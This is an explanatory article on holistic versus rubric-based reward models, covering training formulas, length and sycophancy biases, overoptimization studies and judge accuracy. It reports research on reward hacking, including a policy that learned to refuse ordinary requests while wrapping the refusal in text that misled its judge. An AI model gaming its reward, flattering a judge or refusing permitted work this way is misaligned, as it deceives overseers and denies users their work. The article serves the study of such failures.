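# Decomposed and holistic reward models: which is easier to audit and harder to exploit

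## What the two kinds of reward model are

A reward model is a model or procedure that gives an AI system's answers a numerical score, and training then adjusts the system to raise that score. Developers of language models use reward models when no program can check an answer directly. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot check whether an explanation of a diagnosis is sound and suited to the patient.

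A holistic reward model gives the whole answer one score. A decomposed reward model scores several attributes separately, such as correctness and brevity, and combines the scores by a stated rule. Teachers face the same choice when they mark essays by overall impression or by a marking scheme, and decision analysts have compared the two approaches since the 1970s. In AI training, the choice affects how well an outsider can inspect the reward. Separately, it may affect how well the reward still measures answer quality once a system is learning to raise it.

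### How a score comes under pressure

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A run often repeats this for thousands of batches, so a kind of answer the reward model overrates has many chances to appear and be reinforced.

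Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure to a reward model without training the policy. A developer draws n answers to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With a large n, this amounts to a search for high scores, and an answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does change the policy. For each prompt it draws a group of G answers, scores them all, and computes an "advantage" for each answer i from its reward r:

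$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

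Under this formula, only differences between answers to the same prompt affect training. A reward model that adds 0.2 to every answer's score does no harm, but one that adds 0.2 only to the longer answers changes what the policy learns. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps, so when all the answers in a group nearly tie, a difference of a few hundredths produces a full-sized update. Lambert notes that some researchers drop the division for this reason, although doing so weakens learning from hard prompts where only a few answers succeed. The training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

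### One judgment or several

The most common reward model in Lambert's account is holistic. It is a language model with a small extra output layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number, and developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. A newer kind, the generative reward model, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict, but it can be just as holistic. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. People can read the reasoning, but no stated rule connects it to the scores.

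A decomposed reward model has four parts: a list of attributes, a scorer for each attribute, weights that set how much each one counts, and a combination rule that turns the scores into a single reward. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of such models, writes the design compactly as

$$R = F\big(J(x, y, c_1), \dots, J(x, y, c_K)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, c₁ to c_K the attributes, J the scorer and F the combination rule with its weights.

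For language models, the attribute list is now usually a rubric, a written list of criteria for a task or even a single prompt. Lambert reprints one for a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are softer principles, such as clear organization. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "analytic" rubrics, which grade each dimension on a scale, from "atomic" rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no propositions.

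The scorer is usually another language model, called the judge, and it needs as much care as the list of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a judge specifically to apply rubrics. Several stronger models score sample answers on every criterion, and the judge learns to match their median score. When a criterion concerns something checkable, the judge must also extract the relevant value, and training compares it with one from the stronger models.

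Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the additive rule its standard form in this literature:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A judge decides each criterion separately, and c_j is 1 if the answer ŷ meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The criterion's weight is w_j, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Ordinary math answer checking is the special case with one criterion.

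In their experiments, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding one earns credit. Under this rule, an Essential criterion has the most weight but is not a requirement. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the Essential one still gets 1.9 of 2.9 points, or 0.66.

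### Three answers to a dosing question

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common drug, and the policy produces three answers. Answer A gives the right dose but is clumsy and incomplete. Answer B is clear and thorough but gives the wrong dose. Answer C gives the right dose and is passably written. Scorers rate each answer from 0 to 1 on three attributes.

| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Completeness | Reward, equal weights | Reward, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
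|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, the wrong answer B beats the right answer A because B's score for prose offsets its score for the dose. Best-of-n hides this problem when C is among the samples, since C wins under either set of weights. If only A and B are sampled, equal weights select B and the user gets the wrong dose.

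GRPO is affected even with C present. The equal-weight rewards give advantages of about −0.93 for A, −0.46 for B and 1.39 for C, so training pushes the right answer A down twice as hard as the wrong answer B. The other weights give 0.45, −1.39 and 0.94, so training pushes A and C up and B down. If clarity and completeness share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once correctness carries more than about 0.355 of the total, which is only slightly more than the 0.333 it has under equal weighting.

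A holistic reward model could output the same scores of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.73. A reader could see how the answers ranked but would have no component scores to explain the ranking.

### Designs in between

Many real systems fall between the two definitions. One older design uses a single learned network with several output heads, each trained on human ratings of one attribute, and a formula combines their outputs. The attribute scores are visible, but each is a learned judgment as hard to inspect as a holistic score, and they all depend on the same network.

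Whole-list scoring uses a rubric to produce a single judgment. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the additive rule explicit aggregation. They give the judge the prompt, the answer and all the criteria with their category labels. The judge returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. They think fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret but can be brittle, and that the choice between the two methods depends on the application. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* objects that whole-list scoring doesn't let researchers see the scores for individual criteria or adjust their weights, and that the order of the criteria in the judge's instructions can skew the result. Judging the criteria one at a time avoids this, but requires more computation as the list grows.

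The judge in *OPD Before RL* (2026) is a compromise between the two. It reads all the criteria at once but returns true or false for each, and the additive rule can then be applied to these separate verdicts. But because the verdicts come from a single reading, a strong impression on one criterion may influence the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and educators adopted analytic marking partly to reduce it.

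Combination rules vary as well. Some rubric systems give a reward only if the answer meets every criterion, and others let a safety failure override the other criteria. The tool-use reward in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* starts as the share of required criteria met, minus a penalty for violating prohibitions on content. If the policy causes a side effect nobody asked for, the reward is instead 0.25c − 0.25, where c is the share of criteria met, so it can never rise above zero. An attempt to reach the backend of the test environment gets a flat −0.25, regardless of the rest of the work. This reward is still decomposed and follows a stated rule, but it is no longer a weighted sum.

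### What developers use now

Both designs are in use, and the field has moved toward rubrics over the past year. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are an example. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combined GRPO with a generative reward model, on the grounds that such models generalize better than the older single-number kind and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* kept the overall helpfulness scores in March 2026. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) had replaced the overall score in chat training with the mean of per-rubric scores, which is the additive rule with equal weights.

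*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports dropping conventional scalar reward models altogether for tasks that are hard to verify. It instead uses rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model, with the policy's own network as the judge. The description gives no combination rule, so the use of rubrics alone is not enough to classify the system as decomposed.

For math and code, developers mostly use automatic checks instead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes these checks as cheaper and less subjective, and finds rubrics most compelling where an answer deserves partial credit or where quality depends on factors such as explanation and safety. It also names GRPO as a popular choice for rubric training, so the arithmetic in the dosing example is close to what many of these systems compute.

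Lambert reports that generative judges tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. This need not contradict NVIDIA's reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) illustrates, through an experiment with successive versions of one judge, that the most accurate version on a fixed test need not be the best one to train against.

### Proxy scores, reference scores and reward hacking

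Training raises a proxy score, which stands in for the quality people want but can't measure directly at scale. To check whether quality rises with the proxy score, researchers use a stronger measure that they keep out of training. This measure is the reference score, often called "gold". Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the quality it stands for falls or fails to improve.

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, because the flaw is in the reward measure itself.

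Reference scores show the pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy's gold rating peaked at 803 during training and had fallen to 501 by step 460. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared two judges on the same answers, one from the model family that had supplied the training reward and one from outside it. Before training, the in-family judge passed the answer and the outside judge failed it on 27.5% of all the physician-written criteria that earn credit. After training on a rubric reward, that figure was between 44% and 46% in three separate runs. The policy's answers had shifted toward cases where the in-family judge is more lenient.

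A reference score depends on which judge gives it. In the same study, a third judge ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as the outside judge but gave the untrained model 33.7 points instead of 54.1. Rankings and trends under a reference judge are therefore more reliable than absolute scores.

### Reading a reward, finding its errors, exploiting it

Researchers often conflate three separate questions about a reward: whether a person can read it, whether that person can find its errors, and whether a policy can exploit it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, for example, lists both opacity and over-optimization as limitations of relying on a scalar reward.

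The dosing table shows the difference between them. A reader with no knowledge of pharmacology can trace B's lead over A to the low weight on correctness. If the correctness scorer mistakes B's dose for the right one and gives it a 1, B's reward becomes 0.93 with equal weights and 0.96 with the other weights, the highest of the three in both cases. The table is as readable as before, but only someone who knows the right dose can find the error. If the answer should warn people with liver disease and no attribute covers warnings, no cell in the table is wrong, but a policy that drops the warning to make its answers clearer gains reward.

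A policy can exploit a reward model without any of this understanding. It only has to produce overrated answers often enough for training to reinforce them. So a reward that people can't interpret could in principle still be hard to exploit, if its errors are rare or occur only on answers very unlike those the policy tends to write.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) treats auditability and exploitability as separate questions. It describes a rubric reward as decomposed and auditable, then tests whether rubrics written by language models can still be exploited. The tasks cannot be answered from the evidence supplied, so an honest answer has to say so. The paper checks whether the rubric scores a dishonest answer above the honest one.

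## How a single learned judgment is trained and exploited

A holistic reward model is trained on pairs of answers in which a human annotator or, in many projects now, another language model has chosen one answer over the other. The reward model has to learn from thousands of these choices how to score answers that nobody has compared.

### From choices to scores

Most developers link scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that an annotator prefers i is

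$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimizes the loss

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer one point higher instead, the loss is 1.31 and the push on the score gap is almost three times as strong.

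Lambert reports that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because a second pass risks overfitting, and that most discard how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. A narrow preference therefore counts as much as an overwhelming one. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss for its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

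The advantage of this design is that nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Lambert traces the approach to problems that are hard to specify, because people often can't put their preferences into words. A network fitted to whole judgments can pick up qualities that no one thought to list. In the dosing example, if annotators favor answers that warn about liver disease, the network can learn to reward the warning even if nobody has named warnings as an attribute. The network can also learn how qualities interact. Clear prose is valuable when the dose is right but may be harmful when the dose is wrong, and a fixed weight on clarity can't express that. Both benefits require comparisons that include such cases and annotators who notice the difference.

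### How length acquires reward

The loss rewards any feature that helps predict the choice, including features that played no part in it. In an invented example, annotators compare 100 pairs, each with one long and one short answer, and always choose the correct answer. The long answer happens to be correct in 70 pairs. The network can't verify correctness, but it detects a cue, such as reasoning that looks sound, which points to the correct answer 80% of the time, whether that answer is long or short.

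| | Annotators chose the long answer | Annotators chose the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue favors the long answer | 56 | 6 |
| Cue favors the short answer | 14 | 24 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits each row is the logarithm of the odds. The first row gives log(56/6) = 2.23 in favor of the long answer, and the second gives log(14/24) = −0.54. The only values that produce both gaps are 1.39 points for the cue and 0.85 points for length.

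A long answer now scores 0.85 more than a short one with equally sound-looking reasoning, although no annotator cared about length. This length bonus is correct as a prediction about these 100 pairs, but it becomes a problem when a policy is trained to maximize the score, because the policy can add words without becoming more accurate. In a GRPO group where every answer looks sound, length accounts for all the remaining differences in reward, so training reinforces the longer answers.

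Other surface features can gain reward the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases toward more paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pattern to compressing many criteria into one number, which favors traits that are easy to measure. A policy can usually produce those traits more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

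A bias can also reverse direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one in either concise or padded form. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalized padding so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

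All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. On questions the models otherwise got right, they favored a user's incorrect suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

### The rise and fall of the reference score

Measuring how such errors affect optimization usually takes more human judgments than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with a fixed reference reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized against the proxies. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell.

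They plotted the reference score against how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimized policy writes, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, and then averages over answers. Best-of-n has a simple formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Drawing 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9, and drawing 60,000 gives only 10. With d as the square root of KL, the gain in reference score followed

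$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly quality improves at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it on new data up to 60,000.

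Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping the run early.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the gain that is real is

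$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, quality still rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after more words stop helping.

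An imperfect proxy therefore need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of inference-time methods such as best-of-n in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the kinds of answers that optimization makes more common.

### How much more data helps

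Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those, whose expected quality grows only as √(log M). A policy that stays within K of its starting point also can't gain more than a multiple of √K, however good its information. The smaller of these two limits caps the improvement, so a developer should let K grow with log M. A larger K risks optimizing against the proxy's errors.

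The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reference model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak reference score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact form. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%.

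In their tests, Aouad and colleagues selected among answers from a fixed policy or reweighted those answers to imitate reinforcement learning. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to later work.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning before scoring makes a judge harder to fool with simple tricks. Their reference was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which rated answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned to reproduce its ratings. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference model's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO against each kind of judge.

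Every judge that scored immediately was open to reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the maximum 9 from their own judge while their reference scores collapsed. Enlarging the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak reference score and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Giving the largest judge a rubric written by the reference model raised its agreement with the reference from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policies still hacked it.

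With the reasoning judges, the reference score rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to earn high scores by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding the refusal with text that misled the judge. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. The same method also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing.

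Here the reference model itself failed, and the usual rise-and-fall plot can't show that. Judges trained without access to the reference model's reasoning produced the ordinary pattern of hacking, so the successful judges may have learned its errors as well as its skill. The result also weakens more favorable evidence that relies on a model's judgments. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that a reward model that reasons before scoring produced a better policy than several rivals did, but it measured this by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge.

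### Repairs that keep one score

One fix is to train several reward models and combine their scores, such as by averaging them or taking the lowest. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model then gains less. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on reward model training, describes such ensembles as partially robust. They help only where the models' errors differ. Every model fitted to the 100 pairs above would add the same 0.85 points for length, so their average would too.

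Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the reward model's errors directly, because annotators can judge the kinds of answers the policy has started to write. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final reference score. Going from one round to two therefore raises the score as much as going from eight to sixteen.

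Developers can also add counterexamples. In the example, 40 more pairs with a correct short answer would make length useless as a predictor and bring the reward for length to zero. Adding 100 would push that reward to −0.62, the kind of overcorrection Fein and colleagues found. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this approach. RRM adds examples that break the link between surface features and preference, and CROME generates examples that vary the qualities that should matter.

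Lu and colleagues' method measures how well an answer reflects its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone, using four different answers to each prompt so that quirks of style tend to cancel out. They include the reconstruction error in the reward model's loss. The decoder picked the original answer over a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, and the method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%. In safety training, a proper refusal can look off-topic, so the researchers switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the annotators' choice.

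The most direct fix is to separate length from quality. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats the reward as a quality part plus a constant times the answer's length, so that the network can learn quality separately. Fein and colleagues instead find the direction in the network's internal state that separates padded from concise answers and remove it before computing the score. This reduced the length bias with little loss of general accuracy. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem.

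Removing one bias can also shift the pressure to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. At the strongest setting:

| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

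The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy's answers also became more confident and less accurate, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

Standard tests can miss a reward model's length bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined an earlier length correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, the four newest reward models penalized length after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so they are affected by this within-prompt bias, which the pooled correlation doesn't measure.

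They also prove, more generally, that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the policy writes after the repair, and those aren't in the test set. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported information to certify success. They recommend optimizing against the repaired model with at least two different starting policies, then checking accuracy along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Their argument applies to any reward that ends in a single number, including one computed from a rubric.

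## How accurately attributes are scored one at a time

With a decomposed reward model, the judge makes several narrow decisions instead of one broad one. Researchers can test whether this improves accuracy on a fixed set of answers before any policy trains on the scores. Decision analysts ran similar tests in the 1970s, in which people judged job descriptions.

### How random errors cancel

A person who rates an option on several attributes would give slightly different numbers on another day, so every rating contains some random error. In *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) studied how these errors combine in a weighted sum and when the sum is more consistent than a single overall rating.

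The basic argument follows from the formula for the variance of a sum. Suppose there are k attributes with weights of 1/k, every rating has error variance σ², and the errors on any two attributes have correlation ρ. The sum then has k variance terms of σ²/k² and k(k − 1) covariance terms of ρσ²/k², which add up to

$$\text{Var}(\text{total error}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

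When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/k, because a rating too high on one attribute tends to offset one too low on another. Positively correlated errors tend to have the same sign, so they offset each other less, and the variance stays above ρσ² however many attributes the analyst adds. The table gives the variance of the total as a share of σ².

| Number of attributes | Independent errors | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
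|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

If a holistic rating has the same error variance as each attribute rating, σ², the weighted sum is more consistent unless the attribute errors are perfectly correlated. But a single attribute can be harder to rate than the whole. If attribute ratings have twice the error variance of a holistic rating and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of five attributes has 1.36 times the holistic variance, so splitting the judgment makes it less consistent.

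Unequal weights also reduce the benefit, because the total depends more heavily on a few ratings. With independent errors, the weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 from the dosing example leave an error variance of 0.44σ², compared with 0.33σ² for equal weights. Any error in the weights adds to this variance.

Systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers that every attribute scorer shares, need not cancel at all.

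### Consistency in human judges

Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, compared overall ratings with decomposed ones for jobs described by three attributes. For these simple options, the two methods gave very similar values, whether the outcomes were certain or involved risk.

Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, measured random error directly by having people judge options both as wholes and attribute by attribute, and then repeat the judgments. One group judged options described by three attributes, and another judged options described by five. In both groups, the weighted sum of the attribute judgments had significantly less random error than the overall rating.

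The number of attributes made no significant difference. Under the formula above, going from three attributes to five should cut the error variance by 40% if the errors are independent, but by only 7% if their correlation is 0.6. Correlated errors could explain the result, although the two groups also consisted of different people.

*Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies* (Morera and Budescu, 2001) extended the work to the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare attributes and options in pairs. Decomposed judgments were again more consistent than holistic ones.

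In a Virginia Tech study, *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992), people evaluated six hypothetical jobs at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes, and repeated the evaluations two weeks later. The average change in a job's score between sessions shrank as the number of attributes grew, though each increase made less difference than the last. The correlation between the two sessions' scores did not change significantly, so using more attributes may not have made the ranking of the jobs more stable.

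Averaging may explain this, because a mean of twelve ratings also brings the jobs' scores closer together. If the gaps between jobs shrink as fast as the errors, the ranking doesn't get more accurate. Ranking matters more than absolute error for training, since best-of-n and GRPO both compare answers.

These experiments measured consistency over time or agreement between methods. A person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent, so the results support the argument about random error but don't show that decomposed judgments are more accurate.

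In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters also disagreed on most of the individual criteria for students' economics answers but agreed more on overall performance. This would happen if one rater were stricter than another on some criteria and more lenient on others, so that the differences partly cancelled out overall.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is a common source of correlated errors because a rater's overall impression can push every attribute score in the same direction. Averaging the scores reduces the errors specific to each attribute, but it does not reduce the error from that shared impression.

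Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on everything, so attribute scores would be correlated even with perfect raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit of 12 language models, tried to separate halo from this real correlation. The models scored 977 Portuguese essays, written for Brazil's national school exam, on five competencies. They also scored 1,400 English essays that already had marks from two trained human raters. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency, then measured halo as the average correlation between competencies in the remaining errors.

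The language models averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison was with human raters of two sets of English essays, whose pooled figure was 0.15. The models appeared to show more halo, but the language, essays and attributes all differed. Sunkavalli therefore ran an additional check in which the models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters.

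| Residual correlation between traits | Language models (median) | Human rater 1 | Human rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Second essay set | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The result reversed, and the human figures also rose, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. The human marks were the same, but the figures rose because the statistical model now fitted people and language models together. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved and warns against comparing halo figures across studies.

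There is better evidence that halo can be reduced by scoring each competency in a separate request. When six of the cheaper models did this, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. If these correlations consist entirely of error and the individual scores get no noisier, the formula implies that the error variance of a five-part total drops from 0.45 to 0.33 times that of a single score. This test was also an addition to the pre-registered plan.

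On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest model's scores averaged 189 points below the human reference, and the most lenient model's averaged 30 points above it. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Repeating a request made a model's score more stable but did not make it accurate. The best model's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained raters in only one of four English essay sets.

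GRPO cancels a constant scoring offset but not one that varies with essay quality. On two of the English sets, the models were harsher on better essays, which compressed the differences between weak and strong writing. On another set, the pattern was reversed.

### How often judges get one criterion right

Rubrics for language models usually replace graded ratings with yes-or-no criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,458 human-labeled checks, each pairing one criterion with either a long research report or the full record of an AI agent working on code. They scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores about 50%.

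The best judge scored 94.7 on research reports, and the best on coding scored 89.4. The human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. Coding was harder partly because the records averaged 49,400 tokens, seven times the length of the reports, and the evidence for a criterion could be anywhere in them. Small judges are attractive for training because it requires a great many judgments, but one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 88.1 on reports and only 71.6 on coding.

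A judge can miss a narrow criterion. In one example, condensed from a real case, the criterion was that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to print a secret key, but it revealed a hidden rule by citing it as the reason. The judge passed the assistant for the correct refusal, which the criterion didn't cover.

Small error rates add up over a rubric. If a judge is right on each of ten criteria 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all ten verdicts are right about 60% of the time. At 90% per criterion, that falls to about 35%. One or two wrong verdicts may change a weighted sum only slightly, but a single one can change the outcome if only answers that meet every criterion are rewarded. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges probably do somewhat worse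 on unfiltered rubrics.

A judge's accuracy can vary widely between criteria in the same rubric. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases. On four graded criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, though it was usually within one step. It recognized 70% of the answers labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too long. The reference labels also came from a language model, so these figures measure agreement with another model. Even so, a conciseness score from this judge would seldom penalize padding, and models tend to learn to exploit such gaps during training.

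### Splitting the answer or the reference

A judge can also split the answer it is reading into individual claims and check each one against a trusted reference, as fact-checking systems often do. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this is more accurate than a holistic rubric of similar detail. The judge labeled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference text.

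Zhang compared four sets of instructions. One had the judge split the answer into claims and look for each in the reference. Another had it split the reference and look for each claim in the answer. A third combined these, and the holistic instructions listed qualities such as correctness and completeness but forbade explicit splitting. Each test used 200 questions from one of three datasets. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the faulty answers were incomplete, because Zhang had kept only half of the reference content. In TruthfulQA, they were common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 labeled the following percentages correctly:

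| What the judge split | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 56.5 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 72.0 | 99.8 | 96.8 |
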